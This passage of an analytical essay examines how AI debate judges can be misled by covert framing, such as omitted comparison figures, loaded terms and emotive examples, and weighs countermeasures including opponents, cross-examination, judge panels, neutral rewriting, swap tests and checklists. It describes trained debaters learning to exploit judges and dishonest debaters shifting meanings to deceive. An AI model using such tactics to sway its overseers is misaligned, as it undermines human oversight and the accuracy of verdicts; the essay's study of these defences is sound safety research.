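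AI debate has no close equivalent to professional discipline either. American conduct rules forbid lawyers to give the jury their personal opinion on whether a cause is just, as LexBlog explains. A lawyer who breaks these rules risks losing their licence as well as the case. A debate's designer can make the penalty for a flagged statement as large as they like, but a large penalty also discourages honest statements that resemble appeals.

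A referee that scores sentences one by one cannot consider a speech as a whole, as an appeals court can. In *Caudle*, the D.C. Circuit took account of "the thrust of the entire closing argument" in deciding to consider the lawyer's last remark, although the other side had not objected to it at the time. A referee could do the same if it read complete debates. It could also void a tainted round and rerun it with almost no time or effort, while a retrial takes the parties months or years.

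Courts seldom find out which verdicts were right, so a rule's long use shows that lawyers can work with it, but not whether it makes verdicts more accurate. A debate designer could test this by running debates on questions with known answers, with and without a golden-rule ban, and counting the correct verdicts. It would make sense to start with rules that exist to prevent errors by jurors. Other rules, such as the confidentiality of what clients tell their lawyers, protect something other than accuracy, and a debate has no reason to copy them.

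## Whether opponents and panels of judges correct for framing

Debaters can answer each other's arguments, so a designer might drop the ban on value appeals and rely on opponents to counter framing. A trial lawyer can likewise answer the other side's closing speech instead of objecting to it.

There is a strong case for doing this. The opponent has the file and a good reason to search it, because finding the missing figure may win the debate. Model referees checking clinical notes, by contrast, missed most omissions. The opponent also doesn't need a definition of a value appeal. Against the four speeches about the speed limit, it could simply say:

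> "On comparable roads, where the limit stayed the same, injuries fell from 100 to 92. Adjusted for that, the fall here is 7.6 per cent. 'Protection' is my opponent's name for the lower limit. The injured girl is one of the 40 people already counted, and next month's vote can't change last year's figures."

An opponent can answer covert framing by restoring the omitted fact, replacing loaded terms and telling the judge what the other side is doing. If the opponent objects wrongly, the judge still has the original evidence, which would be lost if a referee wrongly removed it. An opponent in training also improves along with the debater it answers, unlike a fixed referee.

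### Why an opponent should defeat an omission

Economic theory supports part of this case. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Information in their model is verifiable, so the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result as saying that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

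A debate between two opposed sides meets that condition. Let v be the judge's probability of answering "yes" on the facts disclosed so far, and v* the probability if the judge knew every fact in the file. The debater for "no" gains by disclosing the rest if v is above v*, and the debater for "yes" gains if v is below it, so one of them always has a reason to say more until v equals v*. In the speed-limit debate, a judge who has heard only about the 15 per cent fall will probably answer "yes". The debater for "no" then brings up the comparable roads, so the debater for "yes" gains nothing by omitting them.

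Milgrom and Roberts also find that a judge who is well informed and thinks strategically may not need a second party. If the judge knows that figures for comparable roads exist and that the speaker wants a "yes", the judge can treat the speaker's silence about those figures as a sign that they support "no". Competition between parties whose interests are sufficiently opposed can reduce or eliminate the need for such knowledge and suspicion. This matters for AI debate because the judge will often know much less than the debaters.

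The assumptions are demanding, however. An encyclopedia article, *Paul Milgrom*, lists them for a lawsuit: the parties must be equally informed, both must have verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one must prefer the decision that even a naive judge would reach with full information. Two copies of one model with the same file satisfy the first assumption fairly well. The second holds for injury counts but not for a claim that a road "feels dangerous", which the judge can't verify. A word limit also weakens the result, because a debater can make several misleading omissions in one speech and the opponent may have room to correct only one or two.

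Framing is a problem for this argument mainly because the argument treats v* as a single number fixed by the facts. Research on wording suggests that people who know the same facts judge differently depending on how someone describes them. Even after the debater for "no" has disclosed everything, the word "protection", the injured girl and the council vote may still sway the judge. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect opponents to defeat selective emphasis, but little reason to expect them to defeat the other three kinds of covert appeal.

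### Human judges with and without an opponent

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, which was right about half the time.

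| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for mainstream judges, but the 4.7-point difference for sceptics could be chance (p = 0.2).

The most relevant comparison for framing is how often judges abandoned a correct answer. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who started with the right one, the judge switched in about 60 per cent of sessions. In the debates, where mainstream judges who started out right heard both sides, only about 13 per cent switched. Having an opponent seems to protect judges a lot against one-sided argument.

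Rahman and colleagues also had two language models identify the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 43 to 56 per cent for consultants, and rarely told stories, built rapport or encouraged empathy. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-4o without debate training when it has sources to cite. It is weaker evidence about a debater trained on verdicts, which would keep whatever strategies won. The models would also probably class a speech that misleads by selective emphasis as "conflicting evidence", since every sentence in it is factual.

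A second experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three speeches of up to 100 words each. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about the topic.

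Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate (p = 0.028) but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. These percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would mean that about 15 more judges were correct after debate than before. The nine-point gap in final accuracy between the groups could easily be chance, and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Still, this result and the larger COVID-19 experiment together make it fairly likely that an opponent helps human judges.

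In these debates, 74 per cent of judges who were at least 75 per cent confident afterwards were right, compared with 61.3 per cent of judges overall. In Liu and colleagues' rewritten detective debates, by contrast, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a designer who planned to trust confident verdicts would want to check that they stay reliable once debaters have learned to exploit the judge.

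Neither experiment on opposition tested framing directly. The debaters were untrained, nobody told one side to slant its wording, and nobody measured whether the other side noticed. Liu and colleagues did slant the wording, but their opponent replied only to the planned content of the argument. It is still unknown how well an opponent would do if it were free to point out the framing.

### When a critic helps a model judge

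Model judges gained less from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of these models already knew the topics, so they could learn little from a debate.

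The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false general belief. In that condition, debate slightly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. The researchers told these judges both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it for strong reasons, so the models may have differed mainly in how they resolved that conflict. Even so, debate can make a judge with a fixed belief less accurate.

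In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic was useful only when it could classify answers better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where both conditions held, the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, and the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. On the coding problems, using a second consultant instead of a critic did not match the improvement from debate, which suggests that the judge needed an independent check more than extra argument.

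Where the conditions were not met, the critic's presence seemed to make the judge less likely to work through the problem itself. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed under consultancy, but in only 31 per cent under debate, where it mostly summarised who had said what. A judge like that would note that one side calls the lower limit "protection" and the other objects to the word, but this would not help it determine how far injuries fell.

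These conditions favour a critic that corrects an omission, because the critic has the file and the judge does not, and the missing figure is easy to check once someone supplies it. A critic has no such advantage when it challenges loaded terms, because it knows nothing about the word "protection" that the judge doesn't.

Framing can mislead a model judge even when no values are involved. On visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, most of the judges' errors came from adopting the proposer's description of the problem. A judge could carefully check the answer against that description without questioning the description itself. The critic helped by offering a different rule or pointing to a square that the proposer's rule got wrong. Adding rebuttals after the first critique changed almost no verdicts in these tests, though rebuttals might still matter in training.

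Arcadia Alignment tested what happens when a proposer optimises against the judge. In its coding experiments, adding a critic reversed the resulting loss of accuracy, which is the best evidence that opposition can counter this optimisation. To check whether the critic helped only by adding text, the group gave the proposer extra room to think instead, and the proposer still learned to convince the judge at the expense of accuracy. On formal proofs, however, extra thinking helped more than debate did, and a rebuttal from the proposer made its accuracy worse. These results come from 28 questions, all with checkable answers.

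### When frames compete

In a political psychology study, *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people about government spending on the poor and about a rally by an extremist group. Some people heard one frame, such as the importance of free speech, some heard the opposite frame, such as the risk of violence, and some heard both. Hearing only one frame moved people towards its side, even if their principles favoured the other. People who heard both tended to choose the side that matched their own principles.

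Opposing frames can cancel each other's influence and leave the judge to fall back on their principles. That is a good outcome for a political opinion but less good for a factual debate, because the judge is still deciding from prior bias rather than the evidence. Someone who supports lower speed limits would go back to favouring them, and the injury counts would matter no more than before.

Opposing frames don't always cancel out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested frames for and against limiting urban growth and allowing a hate group to rally. They used pretests to identify which frames people considered strong. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly offset each other and left people with views in between. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one, even if people had heard the weak one more often.

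In these experiments, a frame's strength means how persuasive people find it, which has no necessary connection with truth. In the speed-limit debate, the wrong answer has the stronger frame. Suppose the evidence alone would lead 60 of 100 judges to the correct answer, "no". The frame about schoolchildren moves 15 of them to "yes", and the opponent's frame about a nurse who is late for work moves 5 back. That leaves 50 judges with the correct answer, so the opponent's frame has won back a third of those lost to the first.

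An opponent gets the same reward for winning with a correction as with a frame of its own, so it would choose whichever wins more often. If corrections win back 10 of the 15 judges and the frame about the nurse wins back only 5, training will favour corrections. But the frame could win more often with a judge who dislikes speed limits or can't follow a ratio. Both debaters may then learn to use appeals, which leaves less room in their speeches for evidence. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing effects are small when frames compete, which is somewhat reassuring, but the frames in those experiments had not been selected over thousands of rounds.

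When debaters know the judge's views, both can tailor their arguments, and there is some evidence that the effects balance out. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the profiles of real participants and shared those profiles with the debaters in only some debates. The judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. But debaters given only a profile may not know how to exploit it.

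### Accusations of framing

The sample reply at the start of this section tells the judge what the other debater is doing, which is useful when true. But "my opponent is using an injured child to win your vote" also appeals to decency, and it can win a debate whether or not the example was fair.

Judges may be quick to believe an accusation of biased framing. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of those who read a debate with no added bias still reported biased arguments. An honest debater who mentions the girl to illustrate a number could easily lose to an opponent who calls this exploitation. Such an accusation would be even more powerful in OpenAI's human debates, where Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Strong evidence that a debater had misled the judge should therefore decide the debate. This rule sensibly spares the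 judge from weighing every argument, but it gives both sides a reason to allege deception.

False accusations can also make a judge doubt true ones. The critics in Arcadia Alignment's tests could not reason privately, so they often named several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the group reports, the judge was very suspicious. A debater who complains about every adjective may likewise lose the judge's trust before pointing out a missing comparison.

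Another drawback of correcting a frame is that the debate then centres on it. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters did worse when they only attacked the dishonest side's account than when they built their own. In the speed-limit debate, opening with both ratios would probably work better than spending the first speech explaining what is wrong with the 15 per cent figure.

### Cross-examination

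Barnes and colleagues developed a method that could turn some accusations of framing into questions with checkable answers. They had found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous terms. The debater makes a claim with two reasonable meanings, one that is true but doesn't support the conclusion and another that supports the conclusion but is false. The debater defends the first meaning when the opponent disputes the claim, then switches to the second when the opponent disputes the step from the claim to the conclusion.

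In a physics debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, for example, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain this, and such explanations did not work reliably.

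Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the next attack. The honest debater may ask it the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If a dishonest opponent gives the same meaning every time, the honest debater can point to the step that is false on that meaning, and if the answers vary, it can quote them to show the inconsistency. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's attention.

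In complexity theory, this extends the problems that optimal debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Human debaters can only approximate the method, for example by having a teammate wait outside the room, but copying an earlier state of an AI debater is easy.

The same question-and-answer procedure would suit loaded terms. In the speed-limit debate, the opponent could ask, "By 'the first year of protection', do you mean the year after the limit changed, or a year in which the limit prevented injuries?" If the copy gives the first meaning, the judge can read the phrase as a date, but if it gives the second, the debater has assumed what it was supposed to show. The opponent could also ask how injuries changed on comparable roads. The debater would then have to state the fact it left out or visibly avoid it.

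Implied stakes are harder to identify. The opponent could ask whether the 300 schoolchildren are evidence about how far injuries fell. The debater must then either explain how they are or concede that they aren't, which gives the judge grounds to disregard the remark. But the judge has already read it, and mock jurors don't fully disregard what they are told to ignore. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they were working on physics problems and had not yet found rules they considered reliable. They also thought a sufficiently evasive debater might defeat cross-examination.

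### Panels of judges

A panel might dilute the effect of framing if its members respond to frames differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the most accurate method for human judges was to weight each group member's vote by confidence. Accuracy with this method rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Simple majority voting reached 62.5 per cent.

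Most of that gain probably came from the debate rather than the voting, because individual judges in roughly the same pool were right 61.3 per cent of the time. Compared with them, majority voting added about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. The researchers calculated the votes from answers they had already collected, so the groups are not a separate experiment. Discussion among the human judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before they talked and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

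Voting corrects errors that differ from judge to judge. If seven judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 71 per cent of the time. If a covert appeal lowers each judge's accuracy to 45 per cent, the majority's accuracy falls to 39 per cent. The panel's accuracy drops by 32 points, compared with 15 for each judge, because voting strengthens whichever answer most judges lean towards. Repeated votes by one model, which Kenton and colleagues used, have the same weakness, because they reduce random variation but not consistent bias.

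The panels of language models fit this pattern. Increasing a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies from three judges to seven did not significantly change its accuracy under any voting rule. When the copies discussed the case, they tended to conform. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those in the majority. When the rules required consensus, 54 per cent of minority judges changed their answer, and the discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

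Discussion helped only when the panels mixed different models and gave them different demographic personas. The accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent during discussion, while that of panels made up of copies of the same model fell from 50.9 to 48.1. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges were more likely to change their answer if they were wrong than if they were right. Among the copies, the reverse was true. The researchers can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference, and they did not test voting in mixed panels.

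A panel would need members with diverse values to resist covert value appeals, and different models may not have them if their developers trained them on similar human preferences. If a panel included both supporters and opponents of speed limits, calling the limit "protection" might win some votes and lose others, so a debater would gain less from learning to do it. This kind of diversity would do less to offset the example of the injured eight-year-old, because most people sympathise with her whatever they think of speed limits.

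## Changing what the judge reads and is asked to decide

Referees, penalties and opponents all depend on someone noticing a covert appeal. A designer can also use four measures that don't depend on this: neutral rewriting, splitting the question, swap tests and checklists. These change the text the judge reads, the question the judge answers, or the steps the judge takes before answering. Most of the evidence about them comes from outside AI debate, so for debate they are largely proposals.

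### Neutral rewriting

In neutral rewriting, a third model restates each speech in plain wording and a fixed format. A checker compares the rewrite with the original and sends the rewrite back if a claim or figure has changed. The judge reads only the rewritten speeches.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains an instruction that would suit such a rewriter. It tells a model to keep everything relevant to the task but remove "emotionally loaded framing, leading language", flattery and stated opinions. The model should also remove or generalise personal details unless the task needs them.

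The speed-limit speech that relied on loaded terms would come out like this:

> "This road had 40 serious injuries in the year before the limit changed and 34 in the year after. Comparable roads, where the limit stayed the same, had 100 and then 92."

The rewriter keeps the figures and removes "protection" and "victims". But it would barely change the speech that relied on selective emphasis, because "Serious injuries on this road fell by 15 per cent" is already neutral. The debater never mentioned the comparable roads, so the rewriter has no comparison figures to restate. A designer could give the rewriter the debaters' file and ask it to add whatever is missing, but it would then be choosing the evidence, with no opponent to contest its choice.

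The remaining two speeches are also plainly worded. Under the instruction above, the rewriter might change the eight-year-old girl to "one person" or leave her out. To remove the 300 schoolchildren, it would have to decide that they are irrelevant, which is the decision referees find difficult. In a debate about a drug's safety, the same instruction might lead it to delete details of how badly the drug injured patients.

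*JANUS* (2026) offers a way to check the wording. A model compares each sentence with the fact behind it and scores it 1 if the wording favours the institution's goal more than a neutral statement would, −1 if it disfavours the goal, and 0 if it does neither. Every sentence in a good rewrite should score 0, though this check would miss omissions too.

Experiments suggest that rewriting arguments would help somewhat. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, used 250 pairs of English and German arguments in which both took the same side but one was more emotional. GPT-4o toned down the emotional argument, added emotion to the other, or did both, and people said which argument in each pair was more convincing. Their ranking stayed the same in 54 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

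Some of the other rankings would probably have changed anyway, because people don't always give the same answer twice, so the direction of the changes is more informative. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, emotion hurt in 30 per cent of cases and helped in 14 per cent. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics often call for factual evidence.

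On a factual question, then, rewriting an emotional speech could make it more persuasive by hiding a tone that would have put the judge off. This is fair to a debater with good evidence and a poor manner, but it also hides a warning sign from the judge.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) comes closer to what a debate designer would do, because its rewriter put both sides' answers into one style. The aim was to reduce model judges' tendency to favour their own answers. On the paper's measure, this bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The shared style was "attractive" for Llama and "humorous" for Qwen, so the benefit seems to come from making the two sides sound alike, whether or not the style is neutral. The remaining bias may have come from the content.

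A program could strip bold type and capitals from both speeches before the judge reads them. This would remove two devices that critics in the Gemini experiment kept using under a word limit. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested how formatting affects model judges by showing five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Four of the judges strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 per cent of the time on average.

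Rewriting takes at least one more model call per speech, and its errors can change the answer. Crowdworkers who compared a sample of GPT-4o's rewrites with the originals rated their similarity at 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content. In the speed-limit debate, a rewriter that rounded 34 injuries to "about 30" would turn a relative fall of 7.6 per cent into one of 18.5 per cent and reverse the answer. A program can check that the numbers match, but it would have more trouble checking whether the rewrite of a phrase like "may have caused" is equally tentative.

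If the judge never read a loaded term, training would do little to reinforce its use. It would instead reinforce whatever remains after rewriting, such as omissions, well-chosen examples and plainly stated stakes. A debater might also learn to put loaded words where the rewriter has to keep them, for instance in a quotation from a witness. No published experiment appears to have tried neutral rewriting in AI debate, so it is unclear how much influence debaters would regain in these ways.

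### Splitting the question

A designer can also separate the facts from the decision that depends on them. Before the debate, the designer writes down the factual question and the criteria for answering it. In the speed-limit case, the criteria would specify which roads and years to compare, which injuries count, and how large a fall in injuries is enough. The debaters argue about those points, and the judge records a finding on each. Nobody can change the findings afterwards, and they alone determine the debaters' reward.

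If someone has a practical decision to make, a second stage follows that is clearly marked as a discussion of values. The question might be whether the council should keep the lower limit. A debater may argue openly that a 7.6 per cent fall justifies slower journeys on a road where 300 children walk to school, and the opponent may argue that it doesn't.

This arrangement is based on the view that declaring value appeals is better than banning them. An opponent can answer an open appeal directly, but must first convince the judge that a covert one exists. Declaring values also makes the result more useful to people who don't share them, because they can accept the factual finding and decide on the limit for themselves.

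The arrangement may also help the judge answer honestly. A judge who fears that "no" will bring back the old speeds has a reason to lean towards "yes". That reason goes away if the judge knows that the decision about the limit comes later and that the children's safety will count then.

The case for two stages is weaker when it comes to the debaters. A human advocate who has a proper place to argue about values may be content to wait for it. But training will still reinforce covert appeals that win favourable findings in the factual stage, however much room the second stage allows for values, so the designer would still need other protection in the factual stage.

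Courts use a version of this split when jurors decide guilt and a judge decides the sentence. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) suggest extending it by assigning different parts of a case to different judges, because judges have trouble setting aside what they have already heard. In one of their experiments, trial judges read that settlement talks had failed and set damages for a schoolteacher who had lost an arm in a road accident. Awards averaged $2.21 million among judges who also read that his lawyer had demanded $10 million, and $808,000 among those who read only that he wanted "a significant monetary payment". The medians were closer, at $1 million and $700,000.

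A second judge who never heard the demand could not be influenced by it. Adding one is hard in a court but easy in AI debate, where one copy of a model could settle the facts and another could read only the findings before considering values. The experiment shows why someone might want to divide the work this way, but it did not test whether doing so improves verdicts.

Reassuring the judge also conflicts with isolating the judge. Reassuring a judge that values will count later means telling it about the later decision, and Gupta and colleagues found that merely mentioning consequences can move a model's borderline verdicts. Isolation therefore seems better for a model judge. A human judge would probably guess the stakes anyway and may benefit more from reassurance.

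Opponents of the split object that some terms can't be divided into fact and value. "Safe" can be, at least roughly, because the judge can first estimate how many patients a drug injures, and someone else can then decide whether that number is acceptable. "Cruel" is harder to divide. Philosophers call words like this thick concepts, and some argue that a person with no view about which suffering matters could not tell which acts the word covers. A factual stage about the treatment of prisoners could establish the temperature of their cells and the hours they spent alone, but the judge would still have to decide in the second stage whether the treatment was cruel.

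A designer could adopt a fixed definition of cruelty, such as one from a statute, but the values of whoever wrote it would then influence the verdict. Even the speed-limit question depends on a choice like this, since the answer would be yes if the target were 5 per cent instead of 10. Judges also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which may reasonably depend on the harm an error would do. The judge could report a probability in the factual stage and leave the required level of certainty to the second stage.

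The split works best where people can agree on criteria before they know which side the criteria favour. Debaters should have no say in the criteria, because they would learn to argue for ones that favour their side. It would also be safer not to reward debaters for winning the second stage, because training them to make effective value appeals there could teach them a skill they then use when arguing about the facts.

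### Swap tests

A swap test checks whether a verdict depends on framing. After a debate, a model writes two versions of it with the same evidence, framed for people with opposite values. In the speed-limit case, one version would suit a judge who worries about children's safety and the other a judge who resents restrictions on drivers. A checker confirms that both contain the same facts, and a fresh copy of the judge decides each one. The result stands if the verdicts agree; otherwise, the designer discards the debate or sends it to a person for review.

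Researchers already use a simpler swap to deal with judges that favour whichever answer comes first. They show the answers in both orders, then average the results or declare a tie when the verdicts disagree. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found that averaging over both orders raised 50 judges' mean accuracy on seven of eight question sets. On the eighth, built so that the better-looking answer was the worse one, accuracy fell from 48.3 to 45.6 per cent. The preference for one position had been partly hiding a preference for longer answers, which remained because a swap removes only the influence of the feature swapped.

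The best evidence on swapping values comes from *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three small models to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal duties. They reframed each scenario to highlight different values without naming them, so that "a post with harmful ideology" might become "a contested idea raising an open debate". They also wrote vivid versions of the options, and ordinary paraphrases for comparison. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed.

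| Change to the text | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario reframed by values | 39.9 | 36.3 | 47.2 |
| Scenario paraphrased | 18.0 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| Options made vivid | 17.4 | 8.6 | 14.0 |
| Options paraphrased | 18.5 | 11.3 | 14.0 |

Value framing changed about twice as many decisions as paraphrasing, while vivid wording changed no more than paraphrasing did. The comparison somewhat favours value framing, because the reframed scenarios always pushed towards the option the model had rejected, and the paraphrases did not push either way. Most of the choices were practical or moral, and a judge deciding questions of fact may be swayed less.

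The paraphrase figures matter most to a designer because they show roughly how many false alarms to expect. Hwang and colleagues had already sampled each answer several times and taken the majority, so more sampling probably wouldn't remove the false alarms.

Suppose a designer runs 1,000 debates, and framing decides the verdict in 200 of them. The swap test detects 80 per cent of those. In the other 800, rewording changes the verdict 20 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to values.

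| | Verdict changes | Verdict holds |
|---|---|---|
| Framing decided the debate (200) | 160 | 40 |
| Framing did not decide it (800) | 160 | 640 |

The designer discards 320 debates, half of them by mistake. Of the 680 that remain, 40 depended on framing, so the share has fallen from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. That is a large improvement for a designer who can easily run more debates. Having people review every changed verdict would take much more work. False alarms will also tend to occur on close questions, and discarding those leaves easier ones for the debaters to train on.

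A changed verdict is not always a mistake. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers are not evidence of failure if the two versions might legitimately be read differently. Small changes elsewhere in the set-up can also cause false alarms. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two sets of judge instructions with the same meaning on ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed on several questions. The judge should therefore get identical instructions for both versions in a swap test. The designer should also test ordinary paraphrases to learn how often verdicts change without any difference in values.

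Telling the judge to be objective did not help when Hwang and colleagues tried it. The share of decisions that changed rose from between 22 and 32 per cent, averaged over all types of framing, to between 51 and 53 per cent. Guessing between two options would change about 50 per cent of decisions, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general instead of making them more sensitive to framing.

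The judge can instead imagine the swap, which takes less work. *SWAY* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a question presupposes. Telling models not to be sycophantic had no effect or made it worse. Asking them to consider both the presupposition and its opposite before answering reduced measured sycophancy to nearly zero for most models, though Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against the presupposition.

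A debater could still pass a full swap test by using selective emphasis, because both versions would leave out the same facts and the judge might answer "yes" both times. An example that moves nearly everyone, such as the injured girl, could also pass the test if the rewriter keeps it in both versions.

Discarding debates also gives a debater who is likely to lose a reason to make the verdict unstable. If a discarded debate counts as half a win, a debater with a 30 per cent chance of winning gains from having the debate discarded. Giving both sides nothing would remove that incentive, but the side that was likely to win would then lose out because of instability that its opponent caused.

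### Checklists and required reasons

Finally, a designer can require the judge to fill in a form before giving a verdict. In the speed-limit debate, the judge could enter the injury counts on the changed road, then those on comparable roads, then the relative fall. The judge would next list any statement that influenced the decision but did not bear on those figures, write a short explanation, and then choose an answer.

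Guthrie and colleagues recommend checklists and written reasons for trial judges, whom they found to rely heavily on intuition. They gave judges three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and only about one judge in seven solved all three. Another problem concerned a barrel that fell on a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 negligently, and 90 per cent of those break loose. Of the barrels they secure properly, 1 per cent break loose. The chance that negligence caused the accident is

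(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3 per cent.

About 40 per cent of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25 per cent, and about as many chose 76 to 100 per cent. The second group seem to have focused on the 90 per cent figure and overlooked how rarely workers are negligent. A judge who hears only that injuries fell by 15 per cent, and doesn't ask what happened elsewhere, makes a similar mistake. A form with a space for the comparison figure would at least prompt the judge to ask.

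Guthrie and colleagues did not test such forms on judges. Their evidence comes partly from medicine, where a computerised reminder system reduced unsafe diagnostic work from 45.2 to 32.7 per cent of cases. They also acknowledge that a checklist can contain overlapping or unsuitable items, that some items need intuition to weigh, and that judges sometimes decide on one or two factors and ignore the rest. Research on giving reasons is mixed. In one experiment, giving reasons improved people's estimates of the length of the Amazon but made them worse at predicting which advertisement others would prefer.

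Later experiments tested written reasons directly on judges, in cases where feelings might interfere. It seems fairly well established that feelings can influence trained judges. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reported experiments suggesting that judges sometimes rule on emotion. Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, objects that they offer a false choice between emotion and reason, but accepts that liking or disliking someone can sway rulings that should rest only on legal grounds.

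In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave serving Chinese judges material designed to make them dislike a defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from slowing down as much as from writing. When judges delegated the writing, as they might to a clerk, their bias grew stronger. Liu's experiments are the most encouraging evidence for requiring reasons, because many covert appeals are meant to produce something close to dislike of a party.

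The written reasons are less useful for detecting bias afterwards. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges influenced by irrelevant factors could justify the result with a range of legal techniques. As with model judges, a human judge's well-argued explanation doesn't prove that an appeal had no effect.

The details of the form seem to matter a good deal for model judges. Soumik combined scoring on five criteria with step-by-step reasoning and a swap of the answers' order. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not significant. The combination also doubled the number of calls to the judge.

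*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that asking a judge to restate the material before judging made it catch fewer problems. In one version of the test, the share it caught fell from 83 to 65 per cent, perhaps because it then confirmed its own account. Showing the judge well-chosen evidence worked better. Given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about a tenth of the source, it caught nearly as many problems as with the whole text. A debate form could likewise print the relevant lines of the debaters' file beside each item, so that the claim about the 15 per cent fall might appear next to the counts for the comparable roads.

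Adding the right option to the judge's form may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave model judges a separate verdict for claims that combine a true figure with misleading framing, as the 15 per cent speech does. The instructions listed when to use it and included three worked examples, but the judges still used it too rarely.

Liu and colleagues at Brown University suggested checklists for AI debate but did not test them. The closest evidence comes from the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. It suggests that a judge needs room to reason, but it doesn't suggest that a checklist would work better than free reasoning.

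Debaters would tailor their speeches to the form. A debater that knew the items could supply a ready-made sentence for each, which a hurried judge might copy. The debater would then be writing the judge's reasons, as a clerk might, and in Liu's experiments delegating the reasons strengthened the bias. The designer could keep the items secret, though debaters would gradually learn them from the verdicts. Alternatively, the designer could require the judge to take every figure from the file instead of the speeches. That rule is practical for injury counts, but much less so when the file runs to several thousand pages and the judge needs the debaters to say where to look.
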